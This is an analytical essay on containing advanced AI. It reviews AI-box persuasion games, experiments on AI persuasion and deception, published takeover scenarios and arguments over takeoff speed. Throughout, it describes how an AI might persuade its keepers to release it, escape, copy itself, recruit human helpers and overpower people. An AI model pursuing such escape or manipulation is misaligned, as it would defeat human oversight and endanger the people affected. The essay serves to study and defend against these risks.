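Some of these rules favour the gatekeeper, who faces only a human playing the AI and can win by typing "no" for two hours. Others rule out precautions that a real laboratory could take. If a gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed and continue. The gatekeeper also can't threaten to destroy the AI for arguing for its freedom, at least until the minimum time is over.

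In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. His record was three wins in five games, with both losses in the games for large sums. That pattern could easily be chance, since three wins distributed at random over five games would include both small-stakes games 30% of the time. Yudkowsky also thought that the later gatekeepers, unlike the earlier ones, were mostly curious and not sincerely convinced that they could resist a superhuman AI.

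Other people have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player called Tuxedage reports beating a gatekeeper called SoundLogic in 2013, after an earlier loss. Modified rules stopped the gatekeeper from browsing other websites or answering without reading. In the other win in the title, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper and persuaded the AI player to concede. To find out whether beating SoundLogic was luck, Tuxedage played two more games as the AI and lost both. One lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The stakes were $300 for playing, or $750 if Tuxedage won.

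The AI player also won in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* and in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, but lost in *Gatekeeper victory AI box reflection*. Nobody has a complete list of games, and people are more likely to write up a surprising win than a dull refusal, so we can't estimate a success rate from these reports. Tuxedage thought gatekeepers should win by default and any exception was a statistical anomaly.

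The wins refute the claim that no words could persuade a determined person to open the box, at least in a game. They are weaker evidence about real keepers, who would be risking much more than $10. But the AI players were human, and a much more capable system might do better than any of them.

### The secret transcripts

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that nobody could read the winning argument and say that it wouldn't have worked on them. Someone who could resist that argument might wrongly conclude that they could resist Yudkowsky, who would have used a different argument on them. People who defend predictions of AI escape usually have the same worry about naming an escape path. Because of the secrecy, the game also tests whether people will accept a result without knowing its mechanism. Some wouldn't, including a forum user quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* who thought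 that either the tests were faked or Yudkowsky had "creepy mind-control powers". Yudkowsky said only that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

But the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have been swayed by an argument that would work on most people, or by emotional pressure that works on a few. They may have cared more about the story than about $10, or wanted other people to take the danger of AI more seriously. These explanations have different implications for containing a real AI, and the outcome alone doesn't show which is right. *AI-box experiment*, an article from the sceptical site RationalWiki, objects that keeping such records secret goes against the methods of science. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

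Surgeons could test ether without understanding how it worked, but nobody can repeat Yudkowsky's method without knowing what it was. People who tried their own methods often lost. Yudkowsky's own losses make it less likely that he arranged the results with the gatekeepers, since he is unlikely to have agreed to lose with thousands of dollars at stake.

Partial disclosure would have helped. A third person read the log of Tuxedage's win and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which makes it less likely that they cheated, without revealing the argument. Hal Finney, an early reader of Yudkowsky's rules, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before a game to show how firmly the gatekeeper intended to refuse.

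SoundLogic, one of the losing gatekeepers, later thought it over and no longer stood by the decision to release the AI, describing it as something like a phase that had lasted for quite a while. Another gatekeeper who had let the AI out still supported boxing where it made sense. If persuasion often works by producing a temporary state of mind, a compulsory delay and a second person's approval could stop many releases, but the rules of the game exclude both.

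### Controlled experiments on persuasion

Experiments with far more participants than the box games now measure how persuasive real AI systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison with skilled humans, based on four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

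| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week earlier | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
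| Elite debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed a proposal beforehand, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the cause of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This number closely tracked how persuasive each group was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

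In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, participants who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

This is strong evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people by text, but a keeper's situation is different. The participants weren't told to resist and didn't know whether they were talking to an AI. They lost nothing by changing their minds, and giving money away cost them at most £1. A trained keeper would know that the system might be trying to get out. To release it, they would have to break an explicit rule, and they would probably lose their job. We can't infer how often such a person would give in from a 13-point shift in average agreement.

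The AI's effect on participants' attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The donation effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading offers little protection if a keeper can release the system during a conversation.

Repeated attempts could make a real system harder or easier to contain. If it had an independent 1% chance of persuading each keeper, it would have about a 63% chance of persuading at least one of a hundred keepers. But keepers can report an attempt so that operators can stop the conversations. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people complied less over repeated interactions once they saw that the AI was unreliable. That drop in compliance would help against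 a system that was often caught lying, but not against one that stayed honest and useful until it asked for something that mattered.

Keepers may also do better if someone else checks what the system tells them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that AI models allowed to lie could substantially increase people's belief in conspiracy theories. Participants also trusted AI more after these conversations than after ones that debunked the theories. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

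Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely cause, which makes their results more useful than the secret transcripts to someone designing a container. Lampson suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry, and operators could similarly limit the length and speed of a system's messages to its keepers. Even under those limits, the AI was about as persuasive as coached champion debaters, and human players working at typing speed have persuaded their keepers to let them out of the box. The limits also seem to work by reducing the number of claims, so they might do little against a more capable system that needed only a few well-chosen ones.

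## Written takeover scenarios and the criticism of their steps

An AI-box game ends when the gatekeeper opens the box, but a real system would then have to gather resources and overcome the people who tried to stop it. When sceptics ask how it would do that, defenders of the risk argument often answer with a story, usually adding that it isn't a forecast. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes people who think nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do after escaping but still expect the result to be incompatible with human life.

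The argument behind these stories usually has few steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes one version to 12 speakers. In this version, AI systems become vastly more capable, pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, seek resources and their own survival, and then compete against, override or displace humanity. Sceptics want to know what overriding humanity would involve.

### A story as a lower bound

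The best-known answer is in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Yudkowsky that lists 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. He claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with a modest channel to the outside world would easily gain overwhelming abilities that didn't depend on human infrastructure. In his example, the system gets onto the internet, obtains advanced nanotechnology through commercial suppliers and a person who doesn't know they are working for an AI, and uses it to kill everyone at once. He calls this his "lower-bound model" of how such a system would do it.

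A lower bound is a value that a quantity can't fall below. If a human author can think of a plan that would work, a system that plans better than the author has at least that plan available. It may find a better one, but it can't do worse unless it makes a mistake:

chance of success of the system's best plan ≥ chance of success of the plan in the story

This is sound, and it doesn't require guessing what the system would do. But the bound is only as high as the story's chance of success. A story with a 5% chance of working shows only that the system's chance of success is at least 5%. Anyone nearly certain of the outcome has to show that the story is nearly certain to work, or justify the rest of their confidence another way.

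Yudkowsky relies on existing analyses of what nanotechnology could physically do. He also recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without planet-sized computers. They had less to say after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem in 2020. AlphaFold 2 does count against those critics, but predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing molecules that assemble themselves into a factory.

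The example gives the least detail about the step that matters for containment. It begins with the system getting access to the internet, and Yudkowsky doesn't describe how. Elsewhere in the essay he says that a much smarter system could probably find a way out if people just look at its outputs. The box games were meant to support this claim, so the example can't count as further evidence for it.

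### Sable and AI 2027

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a longer story about a fictional AI called Sable. Sable escapes its developer's control, runs copies of itself elsewhere, acquires money and human helpers, and makes itself indispensable during a disaster it caused. It eventually becomes far more intelligent, and humanity dies. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one way things could go, and don't ask readers to believe the details.

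Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others. In their scenario, an American company automates its own AI research and produces a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims. In one ending, the company and the government keep racing against China and give more and more authority to the system's successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the developers slow down and regain control.

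Kokotajlo and his co-authors called AI 2027 their best guess about what might happen, so readers can fairly judge it as a forecast, unlike the Sable scenario. AI 2027 also depends much less on a breakout, because people give the system most of the access it needs.

### Laboratories, factories and followers

Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote scenarios in which AI systems take over more through their numbers than through the brilliance of a single system. Cotra imagined many copies of an AI scientist producing decades' worth of innovation in months. Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still take over if there were enough of them. In his scenario, they could earn money, recruit human allies and develop weapons from a modest amount of property where nobody could shut them down.

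In a forum essay about Cotra, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, one critic argued that research depends on much more than thinking. The number of academic articles published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but scientific progress hasn't obviously sped up. Many fields have to wait for better data or for an idea that makes the next discovery possible. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Yudkowsky cites for its rapid progress at Go, learned by playing against itself, and a scientist can't learn chemistry that way.

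Hardware also takes years to develop. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten years to build and fit out. The critic concluded that a new AGI would need years to build a nanotechnology factory, and that secrecy would make this harder. Military projects are a somewhat awkward comparison because they also wait for budgets and political approval. But an escaped system would have its own delays, since it would start without a budget and have to avoid attention.

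Finally, the critic objected that the stories left large-scale manipulation unexplained. Napoleon and other conquerors relied on personal presence and a record of success, which an AI that communicates by text would lack. It would depend on the loyalty of any human front man it used, and governments could freeze the money it used for bribes.

Commenters disputed all three points. One argued that AI systems would think and communicate much faster than people, so ideas would also accumulate faster among them. Another said AI systems would also speed up the gathering of evidence and the building of tools. A third suggested that better simulations of large but still microscopic groups of atoms could replace many experiments, because physicists already know the relevant laws and mostly lack good approximations.

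The commenter who replied in the most detail argued that intelligence can partly substitute for experiments. A system that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them, and if several technologies could give it a decisive advantage, it needs only one where thinking can replace most of the testing. The commenter expected the step from human-level AI to swarms of nanobots to take between a day and five years, and guessed that the critic would say three to ten years.

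Those ranges overlap, so the two may disagree more about how long people would have to notice than about whether it could happen. That length of time is crucial for containment, because people would have many chances to stop a plan that needs four years of work in other people's laboratories and almost none to stop one that takes a day.

On manipulation, the same commenter pointed out that AGI systems would probably have read the whole internet and talked to millions of people, and that many people in history have ruled through someone else. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since provided better evidence that AI is good at persuading one person at a time, but didn't test whether an AI could keep thousands of people loyal for months while a government tried to stop it.

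A similar debate took place at the newsletter Understanding AI, which argued that an AI would still need human workers because few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or underground cables. One reader answered that people aren't a safe "air gap", because an industry already persuades large numbers of them to believe and act on falsehoods. Another replied that sincere believers do most of the work in movements built on such beliefs, and asked whether software could start one from scratch.

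*The bullseye framework* raises a different doubt, that a system that excels at its job might still be bad at taking over. Developers remove the flaws that matter for a system's intended work and may never notice the others. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories, for example, had no effect on his chess. The reply is that developers have commercial reasons to train many of the skills a takeover would need, including strategic planning and getting people to do things.

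### Capability and power

These objections all accept that the system is very intelligent but deny that this would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) generalized this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it like a separate species. The technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their proposal to divide intelligence into "capability and power". Roughly, capability is how well a system performs tasks, and power is how much it can change the world.

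Many definitions of intelligence combine it with power. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If a superintelligence has an enormous amount of that ability, then calling a system superintelligent already assumes that it can escape its containment. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects that such a definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

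Patel's readers had a good answer, which was that although powerful people aren't the most intelligent, someone with an IQ of 70 is very unlikely to become president, so intelligence still contributes a lot to power. One reader added that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share memories. This matters because human power also came from groups. Humans weren't much more powerful than chimpanzees for most of their history, and they became so more through accumulated knowledge than through innate intelligence. Critics use this to argue that intelligence alone achieves little, but an AI trained on human writing would start with much of that knowledge.

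In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. That seems right for factories, laws and bank accounts. Their argument is less reassuring about software barriers, because a system that is good at finding software flaws needs little besides a computer and a connection to turn that skill into access. To control a country, it would also need the cooperation of a great many people.

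The distinction is therefore a good argument for containment, which works by limiting access, but it doesn't show that a particular container will hold. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. They wrote this in 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is weak evidence against this prediction, since participants had very little to lose and may have been glad to help a charity.

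### Handing over control

A takeover scenario doesn't need an escape if people connect the system to everything themselves. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, a 2025 essay by one author who doesn't speak for the whole institute, argues that the most capable AI will probably already be running much of the economy by the time it becomes dangerous, because it is also the most profitable one to use. The essay explicitly leaves out how a system with only a text channel might escape.

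Its main example is two investment firms with equally good AI. One firm studies each recommended trade until it understands the reasons, and the other does whatever the AI recommends. If the AI trades better than people, the firm that doesn't check can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earn far more money. Competition then leads firms to remove the people who were supposed to keep control.

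This is plausible for stock trading, where speed pays immediately. It is less plausible where competition is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Hospitals and power grids may resemble air traffic control more than they resemble trading firms.

The essay calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the government settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down AI could cost far more, and many people wouldn't believe in the threat.

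However, a tribute gave people little reason to accept any cost. In the spring of 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks because of a new virus, although many people disputed the need. They acted after people had started dying, and they coordinated badly, so the example doesn't show that a shutdown would come in time, but it does show that governments sometimes take expensive emergency action.

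The strongest part of the essay is the standard it sets for arguments. It argues that optimists confuse what could happen with what they should expect. Hackers could choose not to attack a bank, but no sensible consultant would tell a bank to rely on that. The essay therefore advises readers to ask "but how would that actually work?", which is also what sceptics ask about escape. If people who say "somebody would switch it off" have to answer that question, so do people who say "it would get out somehow".

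### A path without superintelligence

Dubber and Lazar say that arguments predicting a gradual loss of human influence are vague, as are those predicting a sudden escape. They instead describe a path to catastrophe that starts from AI capabilities that already existed in 2025.

Dubber and Lazar are concerned with military AI agents that would plan and carry out cyber operations without supervision. Governments have strategic reasons to build such agents and to deploy them before testing them fully. A robot weapon that escapes control soon runs out of fuel or ammunition, but software doesn't have this problem. If an agent could copy itself across many networks, defenders would have to find every copy. Dubber and Lazar think the trouble could start with a deployment that goes wrong or an escape during development.

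They concede that a reliable planning component was still only a technical possibility, and that running a large model on scattered machines would be slow and difficult. They regard these as engineering problems that well-funded states could solve, and conclude that people will "almost certainly" face such agents long before superintelligence threatens them. That conclusion is too strong, because even if every obstacle looks solvable, it doesn't follow that a state will solve them all and then lose control.

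But they don't need a high probability, because their definition of catastrophic risk covers events whose probability is low or unknown. They only need a reason to take precautions, and the path supports several. Governments should keep the tools away from proxy groups. Infrastructure operators should divide their networks into segments, watch for unusual behaviour, and keep manual controls and records that work without computers.

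Much of this advice is old, as its proponents acknowledge, and operators have neglected it because of its cost and because they trust their existing defences. The recommendations are easier to justify because separate networks and manual controls also help against ordinary criminals and accidents, so an operator can adopt them without deciding how likely the takeover scenario is.

### Whether the critic has missed the point

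In many discussions of these stories, a defender offers nanotechnology as an example, a critic explains why it would take decades, and the defender says that the critic has missed the point because the system would use something else. This frustrates critics, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the AI safety community gives them no standard argument or single text to respond to. Defenders reply that an argument about the future can be sound without data on how the future turned out.

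Whether the defender's reply is fair depends on what the story was for. Suppose a listener gives a 10% probability to the claim that a very capable AI could defeat humanity, and a defender gives it 95% for reasons other than the story. Both think the story has a 50% chance of working and treat it as an additional route, independent of any others. The listener's estimate rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, while the defender's rises only to 97.5%. If a critic then proves that the story can't work, the listener should go back to 10% and the defender to 95%.

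These figures are invented, but they show why the two sides react so differently. A defender who says "it was only an example" may be accurately describing their own reasons, but the listener's belief rested mostly on the story. The listener might even end up below 10%, because if the defender picked the most convincing story available, its failure suggests that the others are weaker.

Yudkowsky's essay uses the physical limits of nanotechnology as evidence, not just as an illustration, since he says they are "sufficient to carry the point". A critic who showed that such nanomachines couldn't work would remove some of his support, and he would have to replace it. It would be different if he had only been asked to name a possibility, as Chris Anderson asked him to do on the TED stage.

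Whether a defender can answer an objection by changing the details of the scenario depends on the objection. If a critic finds that one molecule is unstable, the defender can rightly reply that the system could use another. But the objection that new hardware takes years to build and test applies to almost every scenario in which the system needs new hardware, so a defender who replaces nanotechnology with some other invention hasn't answered it.

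Critics make a similar mistake when they refute one takeover story and conclude that people are safe. They have shown only that one route is closed. To support a broader conclusion, they need an objection that covers the other routes, or a reason to think that this route was by far the most likely.

### What a story can support

A careful takeover scenario can show that none of its steps is known to be impossible, which answers the objection that AI takeover is incoherent or violates the laws of physics. It also gives critics specific steps to examine. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide paths to catastrophe into an initial failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure to recover. They argue that each transition needs its own evidence, so a system's exceptional performance on a cognitive task doesn't establish a complete path.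 Judged by that standard, Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example covers much of the final attack but very little of how the system first got out.

A story can't show how likely its outcome is. Adding detail makes it more convincing but less probable, and an author can nearly always write another story in which things go well. The record of one skilled scenario writer also suggests that some steps are much harder to foresee than others. Kokotajlo described the years up to 2026 in a 2021 essay, and Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate. He conceded that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly not even in the right direction. Takeover stories depend heavily on how companies, governments and the public would react, so his record is a reason to trust their later steps less than their early ones.

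Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write their own scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think people's choices leave very different futures open. Kokotajlo and his colleagues regard this refusal as a weakness. It does make it harder to check whether the defences Narayanan and Kapoor prefer would work, and a few contrasting scenarios can help with that even if no one expects them to come true.

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example and the story of Sable both require a system to reach outside computers without permission, so stronger containment and better monitoring would reduce the danger in both, whatever the system planned to do afterwards. These measures would help much less in *AI 2027* or *Takeover Not Required*, where people grant the access themselves and the step to block is their decision to connect the system.

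## Forecasting self-improvement and sudden capability gains

The takeover stories depend on a system capable enough to defeat the people guarding it. Many people who worry about escape expect AI to become that capable through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Sceptics ask how that would work, just as they ask how a system would get out of its container.

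If AI capability rises slowly, operators can test each new system against the container and strengthen the container when a test goes badly. A capability jump, meaning a gain much larger or more sudden than expected from the earlier trend, could leave them with a system in a container they designed for a much weaker one.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

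Good meant this only partly as a warning, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Operators following this plan would get containment advice from the system they are trying to contain, so they would need some other reason to trust the advice.

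The first step of the argument is true by definition, because a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from it, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. The first machine might design a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and so on. Capability would then level off even though each machine was better than the one before.

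### The feedback condition

Suppose that a system's capability is 100 on some scale and that its first round of self-improvement adds 10 points. Let r be the size of each round's gain relative to the gain before it. The second round then adds 10r points and the third adds 10r². If r is below 1, the gains shrink, and however many rounds there are, their total stays below:

first gain / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, the first four rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, and capability approaches 120 without passing it. With r at 1.5, they add 10, 15, 22.5 and 33.75 points, and capability is above 1,200 after ten rounds. The scale and the values of r in this table are invented.

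| r | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 117.5 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 127 | 165 | 196 |
| 1.1 | 133 | 259 | 1,745 |
| 1.5 | 147.5 | 1,233 | About 3.8 million |

After three rounds, it would be hard to tell whether r was 0.9 or 1.1, especially with a noisy measure of capability. After 30 rounds, the system with r = 1.1 would be about nine times as capable as the one with r = 0.9. Someone could therefore measure early progress quite accurately and still not know whether it would level off.

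The condition also doesn't specify how long a round takes. If every round takes a year, even the system with r at 1.5 needs ten years to pass 1,200. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into a year. Real rounds can't keep halving in length, because finishing a computation or getting a chip delivered takes some minimum amount of time.

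There is also no reason for r to stay constant. *Why AI May Not Foom* gives the example of a program running at 25% of the greatest possible efficiency. After doubling its efficiency twice, it reaches 100% and cannot improve further. Programmers usually find further gains difficult before that point, because choosing a good general method brings the largest gains and adjusting the details brings smaller and smaller ones. A process can therefore start with r well above 1 and end with r at zero.

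Containment depends on whether a system's capability reaches a threshold, a point the dispute over explosions tends to obscure. A system whose gains shrink with r at 0.9 will eventually be able to escape a container that can hold anything below 150, even without an explosion, but it will never be able to escape one that can hold anything below 250. A sceptic who shows that self-improvement must level off has not shown that it levels off below what the container can hold.

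### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with people building on each new technology to develop others. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everyone else, perhaps within weeks, though he said his main argument would still hold if it took two years.

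Yudkowsky argued from the structure of optimisation, meaning any process that searches for better designs. For most of history, such processes improved their products without changing how they themselves worked. When evolution produced a better amoeba, for example, evolution went on working as before. Sex was an exception because it changed how natural selection combines genes. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be a much larger exception, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself.

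In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an investor puts in a fixed sum and spends the interest, total earnings after time t are m × t, where m is the rate of return. If the investor reinvests everything, the rate of growth depends on the amount already there:

dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(mt)

He thought that closing the loop in this way would make AI progress either peter out or "go FOOM", his term for explosive self-improvement. Anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

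One reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation sets no boundary between slow and fast. The objection holds for the bond, since money at 1% interest compounds forever and nobody calls it an explosion. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a slow takeoff after saying that nobody could calculate a takeoff's course. Yudkowsky replied that predicting an asteroid's path is different from estimating the size of the small region it must pass through to hit the Earth, and that the range of speeds people would experience as gradual is similarly small compared with all possible speeds.

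That reply would be convincing if every speed of AI progress were equally likely. But people do the early work, at human speed, and AI takes over parts of it one at a time. The reader made this point too, and added that an AI would still rely on the human economy for components. Progress therefore begins inside the small region, and Yudkowsky needs an argument that it will leave quickly.

One of several possible causes he offers is a sudden supply of computing power. He imagines an AI running on a thousand processors that would need another fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or legally renting more. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the planned improvements take five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement also runs on the larger supply. He compares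 this to adding uranium to a pile, which can start a chain reaction although the uranium itself hasn't changed.

In the version with the poorly defended computers, the system escapes before it becomes very capable, so this version can't explain how a contained system would become capable enough to escape. It is a good argument for strong containment early on, because Yudkowsky thinks the break-in might not take what people would regard as genius, and a container that kept the system to its thousand processors would also keep it slow.

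Yudkowsky's evidence from biology is that humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains three to four times as large, yet are vastly more powerful. A few final changes to a design may therefore produce an enormous gain. He said that this "lightly suggests" a threshold, and admitted that five million years is also long enough for many small changes to add up.

### Hanson's demand for a record

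Hanson wanted abstractions that someone could check against history. Yudkowsky had said that changes to the optimising process itself structure the history of life. If so, Hanson reasoned, the largest increases in growth should come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared this prediction with five dramatic events in the fossil record, between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two belonged to the second group and none to the first.

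More recent history didn't fit Yudkowsky's view well either. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by a similar amount, whereas his view suggested that the first increase should stand out. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

Yudkowsky answered that it hadn't occurred to him to derive such predictions, because growth is a poor measure of how fast designs improve. A new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better and need 10% more food. If the supply of prey is fixed, the number of wolves goes down even though evolution has made a better wolf. This is a fair criticism of Hanson's test, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory without a test, which was Hanson's complaint. Hanson hoped that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to history, he had some other data to connect them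 to.

Yudkowsky thought he needed less detail because he was asking only easy questions. In his comparison, a person needs detailed data to predict the doubling time of the next growth curve, but not to predict that there are no rabbit fossils from before the Cambrian period. This makes his argument look stronger than it is, because biologists agree about the fossils, while the people best informed about AI and economic growth did not agree that a smooth takeoff was almost impossible.

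The two men also had competing mathematical models. Yudkowsky's concerns Moore's law, the observation that computer hardware doubles in capacity about every two years (he used 18 months). Suppose the researchers are themselves simulated people who run on the computers they design. Let y be the amount of research done so far, scaled so that computing power is e^y. The researchers work faster as the computers improve, so:

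dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

In the model, computing power rises without limit as time t approaches a constant C. If human researchers double computing power every 18 months, C is about 26 months, starting from an ordinary computer industry. Yudkowsky claimed this growth only for as long as Moore's law would otherwise have continued.

Hanson answered that anyone can get this result by modeling only two things that speed each other up. In a real economy, dozens of factors affect one another in many loops, and the economy as a whole has usually grown exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. He wrote that an explosion requires a loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects". Yudkowsky's model, for instance, leaves out the factories, which don't build chips faster just because the designers think faster.

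Hanson and Yudkowsky then argued about the burden of proof, meaning which side loses by default when the evidence is insufficient. Hanson trusted growth models more if thousands of specialists had tested such models over decades. Yudkowsky replied that the specialists had experience only with human economies, and that Hanson's own model of growth with machine intelligence was no better tested than Yudkowsky's. He suspected that Hanson's dislike of the conclusion led him to ask for more proof.

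Both complaints have some force, but neither offsets the other. If human economies are a poor guide to self-improving machines, that weakens Hanson's forecast without supporting Yudkowsky's. Nobody would then know whether to expect an intelligence explosion, and that uncertainty is a reason to take the possibility seriously but a poor reason to think it will happen.

From the earlier transitions, Hanson guessed that the next one could bring an economy that doubled every week to month, which wasn't a cautious forecast either. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky was over who would benefit. Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with Hanson (2016) record that he found a massive rise in growth rates plausible in principle, but thought it very unlikely that a single superintelligent AI would cause it. For most of history, other people have been able to copy an innovation or trade with the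 innovator, so the innovator's advantage has been significant but not decisive. This matters for containment because, if many systems improve together, operators can use some of them to guard the others.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions whether past trends should constrain anyone's expectations this much. Someone who expects a project to take a month should adjust if similar projects took a year, because people are known to be overoptimistic about their own projects and the record corrects for that bias. It doesn't follow that the future must look like a sequence of three growth periods. This seems right as a criticism of relying on three data points, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's favourite precedents, the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, since each happened only once.

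According to AI Impacts, examples of large, "lumpy" innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance could change Hanson's mind. He expects intelligence to resemble organisms and industries, which improve through many small changes. If he is right, no single discovery will take a system from harmless to uncontainable.

### Thorstad's case and a reply

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a more systematic case for Hanson's side. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which would be a fundamental break in human history. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

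Some versions of the hypothesis use exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same percentage in each period. The system with r at 1.1 in the table above grows this way, gaining 10% every round. Thorstad points out that most versions need hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage itself keeps rising and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date, as in Yudkowsky's model of the simulated researchers. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the first doubling takes seven and a half months and the curve becomes infinite at 18 months.

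Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, meaning that they start with a low probability and need strong evidence. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false just to reach 50%. But it is hard to agree on the starting probability. Someone who thinks that feedback loops normally either die out or grow explosively will not start at 1 in 1,000, and Thorstad's principle gives them no reason to.

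He has better evidence for another objection, that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. Even in semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by putting in far more labour and money.

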